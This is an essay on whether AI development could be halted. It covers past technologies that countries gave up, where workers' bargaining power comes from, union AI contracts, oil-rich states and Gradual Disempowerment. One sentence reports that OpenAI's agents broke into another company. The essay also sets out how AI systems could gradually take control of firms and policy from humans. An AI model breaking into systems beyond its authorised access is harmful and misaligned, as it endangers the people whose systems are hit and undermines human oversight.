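The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant, as suggesting that the two governments may start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027. An incident channel can lead to further agreements. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban that August, but they did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972.

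### Technologies that countries gave up

Rivals have sometimes stopped developing a technology, in some cases while others continued. The technology governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that the record of restraint is surprisingly varied and includes technologies that once looked strategically promising and close to inevitable. He thinks people underestimate this record because a technology that nobody deployed leaves little for historians to study. The lack of records also makes it hard to know why people stopped.

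| What they stopped | Who lost by stopping | Could others see cheating? | Did rivals carry on? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning humans | A few fertility doctors and would-be parents | Hard in a clinic, easy from a child's DNA | No confirmed birth anywhere |
| Biological weapons (United States, 1969) | Weapons scientists | Hardly at all | Yes, the Soviet Union in secret |
| Nuclear weapons (Argentina and Brazil) | Military and nuclear officials | Yes, with inspectors | No, they stopped together |
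| Supersonic airliners (United States, 1971) | Boeing and its workers | Yes, at once | Yes, at a loss |
| Nuclear power (Germany, 2023) | Power companies and their customers | Yes, at once | Yes, France and China among others |

Human cloning is the closest example of a worldwide halt without a binding world treaty. Dozens of countries have banned it, though not the United States, and no one has shown that a cloned baby exists. The company Clonaid announced one in December 2002 but never produced proof. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. A country that clones people also gains no obvious advantage over one that doesn't, and many scientists would be ashamed to try.

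President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. Both countries then signed the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspectors. The Soviet government responded by secretly expanding its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in what looked like a civilian drugs organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992.

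The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet programme, but the United States never resumed its own. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military use, so it lost almost nothing by halting alone.

Nuclear weapons are a closer match to the race tables, and Argentina and Brazil are an example of rivals who moved from 1 to 3. Each had a secret enrichment programme and suspected the other's. In the late 1980s their presidents began visiting each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two governments set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' nuclear material. Neither built a bomb. Their rivalry was fairly mild by then, and both had recently replaced military governments with elected ones.

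Other countries gave up their nuclear programmes under pressure or behind an ally's protection, as Taiwan did when the United States forced it to stop in 1988. Libya surrendered its programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including all the strongest military powers.

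The United States stopped developing a supersonic airliner while its rivals continued, and it did better than they did. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding the project, after campaigns about its cost and noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde but put only 14 into airline service, and the Soviet supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing laid off thousands of people in Seattle, but it went on selling its slower 747 for half a century.

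Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after paying the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. France still gets around two thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants. German households may have paid more for power, and Germany burned more coal than it otherwise would have, but French reactors did Germany no harm, and France even sold it electricity.

In most of these cases, a country could stop alone without its rivals' progress hurting it much. Nuclear weapons are the clear exception, and the countries that stopped pursuing them usually had a partner that stopped too, a protector, or little choice.

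### More profitable and more general

The usual objection to this history is that AI would make its owners far richer than any of these technologies did. Roughly 40 per cent of the value of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and a record third of Americans' wealth is in those shares. No parliament has given up anything that large. Opponents of a halt can add that AI is useful for almost everything, including weapons and scientific research, so a country that fell behind in AI would fall behind in much else.

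Grace replies that people do give up valuable things. One of her examples is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that by her figures kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Another is altering human genes, which hardly any country pursues even though it might make a country more competitive. These are fair examples, but the gains would have gone mostly to patients and future children, and no company had hundreds of billions of dollars invested in either technology.

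Profit is also a stronger objection to a domestic halt than to a halt between rivals. It explains why investors would fight the law, but it does not by itself show that a rival's progress would hurt the country that stopped. France's reactors, for example, did not hurt Germany after Germany gave up nuclear power. The case for the prize game rests mainly on military power and the chance of a lead that nobody can close, and in those respects AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like Concorde.

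Each country that gave up a technology had a substitute. Nixon kept his missiles, travellers kept their ordinary jets, and Germany had coal, gas and wind. A country that halted AI would keep today's models, which would still be useful, since its firms could go on finding uses for GPT-6.2 Astra for years. It would lose whatever later models could add, and that loss would grow for as long as rivals continued.

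The generality of AI technology would weaken a halt mainly by making it harder to inspect. The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons factories because the same tanks and fermenters are used to make vaccines. In the same way, the chips that train a forbidden model can also be used to answer customers' questions, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with power stations, which can also produce material for bombs, and they dealt with it by keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors of an AI halt would have to keep such accounts of chips and know what each large cluster had been used to compute.

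## Where workers' leverage comes from

Every route to a halt discussed so far depends on governments, which would have to pass a law, sign a treaty or send inspectors to count chips. Workers might instead refuse to do work that AI companies, or the wider economy, can't do without. The argument's fifth premise is that workers have this power only because others need them, and the sixth is that AI will end that need.

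### What people can withhold

A group's leverage is the loss it can cause others by withdrawing something they need. Working people can most obviously withdraw their labour, but they can withdraw other things too.

| What they withdraw | Who bears the cost | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | Employers and their customers | Polish shipyard workers struck in August 1980, and the government accepted an independent trade union |
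| Taxes | Governments | Millions of Britons refused to pay the poll tax in 1990, and the government announced its abolition the next year |
| Military service | Governments at war | French soldiers refused to attack in 1917, and their generals put off large offensives |
| Custom | Sellers | Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's buses for 381 days from December 1955 |
| Votes | Politicians | Pensioners can vote out a party that cuts pensions |
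| Public order | Governments and property owners | Food riots in eighteenth-century England often led magistrates to press merchants for lower prices |

AI would weaken some of these sources of leverage more than others. A strike by clerks does no harm to an employer who no longer needs them. Taxes on people's incomes and wages supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue, so a tax strike would hurt the government now, but much less if it came to get most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies. Voting power doesn't depend on economic usefulness, so a retired cleaner's vote counts as much as an engineer's.

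War has raised workers' leverage in the past. In *Forces of Labor*, the sociologist Silver (2003) argues that workers gained bargaining power over their governments in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when rival empires needed them in armies and factories. Governments expanded workers' rights to keep them loyal.

One argument in Monthly Review's *An Exchange* is that owners always depend on labour and rulers on the public, but that people can use this dependence only through organisations and shared ideas that take a long time to build. Economic change can destroy those organisations and ideas while the dependence continues. This is a hopeful view because people can rebuild an organisation, but they could not restore the owners' dependence on them if AI ended it.

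### Skill, position and organisation

Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguishes two kinds of worker power. Associational power comes from workers forming organisations such as unions and parties, while structural power comes simply from their position in the economy.

Silver divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace power when their skills are scarce, when unemployment is low, or when they can live on something other than wages. They have workplace power when stopping their own small part of production also stops much of the rest. A few workers on one section of an assembly line can shut down a whole factory, and dockers or railway workers in a country that depends on exports can disrupt the entire economy.

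A translator loses marketplace power as soon as AI makes translation plentiful, even if she keeps her job. Workers in key positions keep their workplace power until their employer finds a way to stop depending on them.

Predictions that technology would end organised labour have been wrong before. Silver recalls that early twentieth-century observers expected mass production to destroy unions, because it made craftsmen's skills obsolete and filled factories with workers who had little in common. Once unions had organised those factories, people came to see the assembly line as a source of workers' strength. When manufacturers later moved to cheaper countries such as Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, workers there built powerful labour movements. AI may likewise create key positions that nobody has noticed yet. But a company that moves its customer service to a data centre gains very few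 new employees who might organise.

Wright also argues that owners do best when workers are disorganised and worse as unions grow, but that beyond some point further growth starts to help owners, partly because workers with secure jobs are more willing to accept new technology. This is a problem for supporters of a halt, because the unions best able to resist AI may also be the ones that can negotiate the best terms for accepting it.

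### A strike at a firm that makes 100 a day

Suppose 100 workers produce goods worth 100 a day, and AI gradually takes over their work. If AI can replace any of them equally well, a strike stops only the work that people still do:

daily cost of a strike = 100 × (1 − share of the work that AI covers)

Suppose that production consists of ten essential tasks, with ten workers on each, and that AI takes over one task at a time. Even when AI does nine of them, the ten people on the last task can stop all production.

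| AI covers | Workers left | Cost if AI can replace anyone | Cost if every task is essential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the work | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first firm, each striker always costs the owner 1 a day, so the workers' leverage shrinks in proportion to their numbers. In the second, each striker costs the owner 1 a day at first, 2 when half the workers have gone, and 10 when only ten remain. Their combined leverage therefore stays at 100 until the owner automates the last task, when it drops to zero.

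These figures overstate the owner's loss, because he saves wages during a strike and some customers will wait. The pattern still matters for a halt. In the second firm, the last ten workers could demand very high pay, which gives the owner a strong reason to automate their task next. They would also be better off than ever, while the 90 who had already gone would have good reason to want a strike but couldn't call one.

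### When AI can do everything

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where this could end. He assumes that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. (He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

Restrepo separates two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price soars if it doesn't. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay the same size without holding growth back. He proves that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

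In either kind, nobody can earn more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. Wages stay above zero because computing power is still scarce. Total wages end up higher than before AI if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. But they no longer grow as fast as the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." Restrepo's model contains no strikes, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $100 a day, and the computing power needed to do her job also costs $100 a day. If she goes on strike, her employer can spend her wage on computing power and lose nothing, so she has no leverage even though she has a job and a decent income.

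How abruptly this happens depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, employers automate work gradually and wages change smoothly, which would give unions some warning. If the limit is know-how, employers automate each task as soon as somebody discovers how. Workers whose tasks still need people earn a premium until AI can do the last of those tasks, and then their wages drop at once, much as leverage does in the second firm.

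Restrepo's own figures suggest that labour as a whole could matter for some time. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would take 13 to 23 years to catch up. The comparison is crude and probably overstates how long people would keep their advantage, since software that fills in tax returns needn't imitate a whole brain. Particular occupations could lose their leverage much sooner.

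### The Luddites who had leverage

One group of Luddites, the croppers, had a strong bargaining position. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears, and a careless cropper could ruin the cloth. In 1802 they struck against Benjamin Gott, the biggest manufacturer in Leeds, because he had taken on two apprentices who were too old under the trade's rules, and he gave way. Their threats helped keep finishing machines out of the town for years.

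Parliament repealed the old laws against such machines in 1809, and mill owners elsewhere in Yorkshire began to install them. The croppers then began breaking machines, as a weaker group might have done from the start. Soldiers occupied the district, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. According to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817, when about a third of the croppers had no work.

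Handloom weavers had much less leverage, because plain weaving was easy to learn and too many people did it. Skidelsky recounts that the economist Nassau Senior advised them to "get out of that branch of production", and that 250,000 handloom jobs disappeared between 1820 and 1860, while average real income in Britain rose.

The croppers' story supports the fifth premise better than the weavers' does. Employers made concessions while they needed the croppers' labour, and stopped once they had machines to do the work and Parliament's support. The two causes are hard to separate, because the machines could not have spread so easily if the law had still forbidden them.

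### What unions have won on AI and automation

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents Hollywood screenwriters, struck for 148 days in 2023, according to Rutgers. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the strike halted much of the entertainment industry and that 99 per cent of voting members approved the resulting contract.

The WGA deal stopped studios from using AI to cut writers' pay. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that if a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated script to improve, it must treat her as the first writer and can't pay her only a rewriting fee. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* reports that a studio can't require a writer to use AI, though she may choose to if the studio agrees.

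The guild won little more in 2026. According to the WGA's summary, the new contract keeps the 2023 terms and adds that studios must tell the guild if they license scripts for training a commercial AI system, and the guild can then ask for talks. The guild concentrated on its health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had shrunk and fewer writers had jobs. A union has less labour to withdraw when its employers are making fewer shows, even if no writer has lost a job to AI.

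Film and television actors also struck in 2023, for 118 days, but not in 2026. Associated Press' *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of voters approved the new contract, although only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had been expected to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. The tax would have required a producer who used an AI performer to pay the union what a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studios refused to consider it because they saw the use of such performers as still hypothetical.

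Instead, studios agreed not to put an AI performer in a role that a union member could play unless the AI performer brings "significant additional value", which the contract doesn't define. A producer who wants to use one must bargain with the union, which can take the dispute to an arbitrator. The union expects this to take about a month, and hopes that the delay and the risk of damages will deter producers. According to TheWrap, no union could negotiate an outright ban.

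TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers may not use a performer's digital replica to replace her during a strike. This is the most important term for the actors' future leverage, but it binds only companies that have signed the contract, and a start-up that makes films entirely with AI has no reason to sign.

Both unions also agreed to four-year contracts instead of the usual three, and the writers' contract runs until May 2030. In October, actors also approved four-year terms for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). If AI could cover 10 per cent of a studio's writing in 2026 and half of it in 2030, a strike that would cost the studio 90 a day in 2026 would cost it 50 a day in 2030.

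Dockers have much more workplace power than actors. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. JPMorgan analysts estimated that the strike could cost the American economy about $5 billion a day, or more than $100,000 for each striker, though other estimates were far lower. The union went back to work after employers offered a pay rise of 62 per cent over six years, and the two sides continued to negotiate over automation. Their January 2025 contract bars equipment that runs without a human operator and requires new jobs to accompany semi-automated machinery. Trump, then president-elect, had publicly backed the union.

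West Coast dockers had made a different bargain in 1960, letting employers bring in labour-saving machinery in return for about $29 million, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. This early form of sharing the gains fits Wright's argument that a strong union can make new technology easier to introduce.

None of these contracts limits how capable AI may become. The closest is the actors' 2025 commercials contract, which, according to SAG-AFTRA, requires companies to get a performer's consent before using her data to train AI. Developers can still train on other data. The unions were bargaining with studios and port operators, which don't build the most advanced models and so could not have promised a halt.

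### How much work AI has taken so far

In film, the studios' refusal to discuss the Tilly Tax suggests that AI had replaced few actors by the spring of 2026. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employment was falling among young workers in exposed American occupations but not among older ones. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and journalists, and compared their use of chatbots with official pay records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reports no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation, and rules out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

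The Danish data end in 2024, and today's models are much better. Danish employers may also have adjusted in ways that take longer to appear in pay records. But most of the workers in the study were using chatbots and still had the same jobs at the same pay, so widespread use does not by itself show that AI is replacing workers. The same caution applies to OpenAI's figures on rising business use.

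The American findings are more worrying for unions than they look. An employer who stops hiring 23-year-olds doesn't have to dismiss anybody, so nobody has a grievance to strike over. The union keeps its leverage for a while because the employer still needs its experienced members, but its membership shrinks each year as older members retire and nobody replaces them.

American workers had lost much of their power before chatbots came into use. In 1970 nearly 2.5 million of them took part in stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers. Fewer than 460,000 did in 2023, the year of the Hollywood strikes, and about 270,000 did in 2024. The workforce had roughly doubled since 1970. Union members fell from 20 per cent of employees in 1983 to just under 10 per cent in 2024. Most of this decline is a loss of associational power, which workers could in principle regain while employers still need them.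 The sixth premise may turn out to be right, but in late 2026 it is premature for most jobs.

### The people who build AI

A general strike against AI would need millions of people. A strike by those who build it would need far fewer.

| Group | What their refusal would stop | What AI's growth gives them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | New models, almost at once | High salaries, and often shares in their employer |
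| Chip makers | New chips, while existing ones kept running | Secure jobs, and in some firms a share of profits |
| Electricians and pipefitters | New data centres | Record amounts of work and overtime |
| Grid operators | Power to data centres already running | Little directly |

Researchers have the most leverage per person, and they have used it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and many of them were also waiting to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's survival.

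A researcher who expects AI to do her job within a few years could still get rich from that breakthrough if she owns shares in the laboratory. Her reasons for stopping would have to be mostly moral, or come from fear for her own life. The AI employees' statement in July shows that such reasons do move people, though its signers went on working.

Chip workers have less power than their importance suggests, partly because modern chip factories are highly automated. The largest union at Samsung Electronics, a South Korean chip maker, held its first strike in July 2024. Thousands joined, but the company said production had not suffered. In September 2025, workers at its rival SK Hynix, which makes memory for AI chips, used their leverage to win bonuses worth 10 per cent of the company's operating profit, so a halt to AI progress would now cut their pay.

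Grid operators, who gain the least from AI, could do the most immediate damage to it, but they would struggle to confine a strike to data centres. Hospitals and homes depend on the same control rooms, and many data centres have backup generators or even their own gas turbines. American law also protects strikes over what a customer does with the electricity much less than strikes over pay and conditions, and the president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety.

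That leaves the construction trades, whose leaders mostly want to build data centres. But building workers have refused profitable work before. In the early 1970s the New South Wales branch of Australia's Builders Labourers Federation declined to work on projects that would destroy parks, old houses or working-class neighbourhoods. It imposed more than 40 of these "green bans", usually at the request of local residents, and saved much of The Rocks, the oldest part of Sydney.

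Conditions favoured the bans. Sydney was in a building boom, so a labourer who turned down one job could find another, and each ban stopped one site while the rest of the industry kept running. A pipefitter in Virginia who refused to work on data centres might have to take ordinary construction work at lower pay. He would also be refusing work in the boom that gives him his leverage.

The green bans ended when the federation's national leaders, backed by employers, took over the New South Wales branch in 1975 and expelled its leaders. American national unions can also take control of a local branch, so a branch that refused to build data centres might have to win over its own national union before it could pressure an AI company.

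## How owners and governments could proceed without workers' consent

Most of the few workers who could stop AI progress today benefit from it. The argument's sixth premise is that even they will lose their leverage as AI takes over their work, and that owners will then be able to keep building AI whatever anyone else wants. But owners who no longer need workers still need governments to let them continue. Governments need tax revenue, soldiers and police who follow orders, a public that mostly obeys the law and, in a democracy, votes. Owners could permanently ignore workers only if AI also made governments less dependent on these things.

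### How far each step has gone

Forecasts of how this could happen involve roughly five steps, and no country has completed any of them.

| Step | What exists in late 2026 | What remains a forecast | What it would require |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI replaces strikers | AI does part of the work of coders and call-centre staff | Whole industries run through long strikes | AI that covers every essential task |
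| Governments live on AI profits | Some governments live largely on oil | Taxes on AI replace taxes on pay | Large profits that companies can't move abroad |
| Machines police and fight | Drones and face recognition, mostly under human direction | Forces that need few people | Machines that are reliable and obedient |
| AI shapes opinion | Algorithms choose what people see | AI stops a majority from forming or acting | Control over what most people read and watch |
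| Votes count for less | Lawyers and officials use AI to draft documents | Politicians follow AI advice they cannot check | Laws too complex for people to follow unaided |

Automation has helped a company keep operating during a strike before. About 675,000 American telephone workers struck against AT&T in August 1983. Most callers barely noticed, because machines connected most calls and managers stood in for many of the operators. But repairs and new installations piled up, and the unions won a pay rise after three weeks.

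Tax revenue is a harder problem. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

(1 − a) ÷ (1 + e × (1 − a))

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *e* measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. Labour now gets about 60 per cent of American income. If *e* is 0.5, the government could raise at most 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46 per cent of national income, from labour. If labour's share fell to 10 per cent, it could raise less than 10 per cent, whereas federal taxes alone now come to about 17 per cent.

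The government would then need to tax AI companies' profits, but Irwin and colleagues warn that multinationals can avoid tax by assigning their software to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. The government could therefore lose workers' taxes without gaining much from the companies, which would leave it short of money instead of freeing it from dependence on its people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on soldiers and police restrains governments, because a government can't treat the population it recruits from too badly and because individual soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed robots would have no family ties to protesters that might lead them to refuse. They would have to obey reliably,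 however, and generals may prefer soldiers after reading that OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

AI might weaken protest without changing anyone's mind. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) models the difference between public and private information. People in a city square can see how many others have come, but people reading personalised feeds may all be angry about the same thing without knowing that others are too, and few will risk protesting alone. This is a theoretical result by an independent researcher, and there are counterexamples, such as the French "yellow vest" protests of 2018, which spread through Facebook groups.

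Elections could continue throughout, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until neither politicians nor voters can judge the answers. By then, a government that wanted to halt AI might have to rely on AI to work out how.

### Neglect with and without a motive

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explain why the powerful might stop caring about everyone else. They assume that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their leaders' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that relies on income tax gains from building schools, because educated people earn more. A software company short of engineers offers them free meals and does their laundry.

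If AI does the work, the first reason disappears, and with it much of the bargaining power behind the second. Drago and Laine apply this even to jobs that people want humans to do. Most parents would still prefer a human teacher, but a government that earned nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for one. A country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone a basic income might also fall behind rivals that didn't.

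*The Intelligence Curse* describes this as a tendency, not a certainty, since cultures and institutions also shape what governments do. In one of its historical examples, a small elite of chariot riders dominated ancient battlefields because bronze was scarce. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth spread more widely. Drago and Laine therefore want people to build technologies that keep humans economically useful, rather than rely on the goodwill of whoever owns AI.

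Kulveit and his colleagues describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, which requires neither a selfish ruler nor a plan. People steer an economy deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a shop. They also steer it without trying, because firms have to pay them to get work done and have to make things they want to buy. If AI replaced people, both kinds of control would weaken.

Each decision could be sensible on its own. A firm lets AI choose its suppliers because its competitors have done so and cut their costs. A ministry lets AI draft regulations because it has a long backlog. The firms that save money this way can spend more on lobbying for laws that help them replace more workers. Nobody needs to want the overall result, and firms that hold out lose business to those that use AI.

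The two accounts overlap, since Drago and Laine also write about competition between states, but the accounts have different implications for a halt. If neglect comes mainly from the incentives of the powerful, owners gain from it and will defend it, though decent leaders could resist those incentives. If it comes from competition, replacing the leaders achieves little, because their successors face the same pressure. Owners would eventually lose control as well, because AI systems would choose their investments and run their firms. Owners who believed this would share workers' interest in a halt, which would weaken the argument's second premise.

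Neither account has much direct evidence from AI. Both instead cite governments that already get their income from something other than their people's work. Kulveit and his colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process they describe.

### What oil money did to governments

A rentier state draws much of its revenue from foreign payments for something like oil. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether such states are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, recent political history and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By his estimates, a country whose fuel exports equalled 45 per cent of its national income, as Nigeria's did, would score about 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy than a similar country with no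 fuel exports.

Ross found at least limited support for three explanations, and each has a counterpart with AI:

- Governments with oil money can tax people lightly, spend on patronage and keep independent groups from forming, so fewer people demand a say. AI profits could pay for the same things.
- They can spend more on soldiers and police. An AI-funded government could buy machines instead.
- Oil makes a country richer without giving most people more education or specialised jobs, which elsewhere help them to organise and bargain. AI could take away the specialised jobs they already have.

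*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, rejected the finding. Nigeria and Denmark differ in far more than oil, and no list of controls covers all the differences. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil or minerals made governments more authoritarian. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his article, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method of this kind.

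Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with oil became democracies about as often as those without it. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and the gap was wider still for the biggest producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, which let rulers spend the money themselves.

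Their explanation suggests a problem with sharing AI's gains. Private companies now collect most of the income from AI, as foreign companies once did with oil. Sharing would send much of that income through the government, which could then more easily ignore its citizens' views. Kulveit and colleagues, who don't use the oil data, also argue that redistribution shifts the problem from the economy to the state and gives the state economic power over people who used to fund it.

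The evidence is weaker on whether oil money destroys existing democracies, because the studies mostly examine whether dictatorships become democratic. Norway remained one of the most democratic countries anywhere even though Ross ranked it sixteenth in the world for reliance on fuel exports in the mid-1990s, ahead of Iran. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Ploeg (2011) names Botswana, which Ross ranked first in the world for reliance on non-fuel minerals, as another success.

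Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press when companies struck oil there in 1969. Most rich democracies have similar institutions today, which is a reason for hope. But Norway's government gets only about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work, pay tax and serve in the army. Its example shows that a good democracy can survive a windfall, but not what happens to one that has no use for its people's labour.

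Even dictators with oil have needed workers and soldiers. Iran's Shah spent much of his oil money on a large army. In the autumn of 1978, oil workers went on strike and cut the country's output by more than two thirds. The following February, the generals declared themselves neutral and his regime fell. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, partly because it could replace both the workers and the soldiers.

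Oman and Equatorial Guinea have about the same oil income per person, and autocrats have ruled both since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers build welfare states when they fear for their survival. Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion.

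### Why workers might not believe a promise to share

If fear makes rulers share, they may stop sharing when the fear passes. A promise is hard to believe when whoever makes it will later have both the power and a motive to break it. Economists call this a commitment problem.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote, knowing that those men would tax them. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The elites could have offered money instead, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have trusted the payments to continue once the threat of revolution had passed.

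Their model works roughly as follows. Suppose a worker earns 1 a year, or 1.5 in any year when the rich share as much as taxes can raise. After a revolution he would earn 1.2 every year from then on, because the fighting destroys much of the country's wealth. Revolt is possible only in some years, and q is the chance that it is possible in any given year. He values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's.

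In a year when revolt is possible, the rich offer to share. He knows they will stop in the first calm year. Converted into a steady yearly income, their offer is worth

1.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − q)

If revolt is possible every other year, the offer is worth about 1.28 to a poor person, and he accepts it. If revolt is possible only one year in ten, the offer is worth about 1.10, and he would rather revolt. The rich can then prevent a revolt only by giving poor people the vote. Poor people are the majority, so they will set the tax every year, and he can expect 1.5 from then on.

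A promise is therefore easier to believe when the threat of revolution is constant, and worthless when it is rare. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of its time, built a welfare state under its existing rulers. Revolutions abroad may also have frightened governments. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands followed the French and German uprisings of 1848.

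AI would weaken both of the worker's protections in this model. Better surveillance could bring q close to zero, and then the rich would have no reason to offer him anything. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. But in Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced literacy and property tests, even though the constitutional amendment protecting their right to vote had not changed. Planters still needed their labour, but that was not enough to protect them.

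### The three classes vote again

In the original vote, workers wanted sharing most, and their support for it defeated a halt. That result assumed they trusted the government to keep sharing. If they expect it to stop once employers no longer need workers, then voting for sharing only delays no sharing by a few years. The choice is then effectively between a halt and no sharing, and the halt wins by two classes to one.

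Workers needn't be certain that the promise will fail. Suppose that, compared with a halt, lasting sharing would make a worker $3,000 a year better off, while no sharing would make him $5,000 a year worse off. If c is the chance that sharing lasts, he should choose to continue only when

3,000 × c > 5,000 × (1 − c)

which means that c has to be above 62.5 per cent. A promise that is slightly more likely than not to hold would still leave him voting for a halt.

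A later Congress could also lift a halt, so workers might doubt that promise too. But a halt leaves people with the work that today's models can't do, which gives them some power to defend the halt. If owners share the gains while AI advances, workers gradually lose the power that protects the sharing. Owners who fear a halt therefore have a reason to find a promise that workers will believe, at least while workers' votes can still hurt them.

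### What could make sharing credible

One possibility is to give people capital instead of payments. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey proposals for an economy in which AI does all essential work. They argue that income would then flow to the owners of chips and robots, because these would be the scarcest things production needs, and that only policies that reach those owners would reduce inequality for long. They favour either "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake, or a basic income paid from taxes on capital.

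Both would be large changes. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42 and ownership of public shares scores above 0.9.

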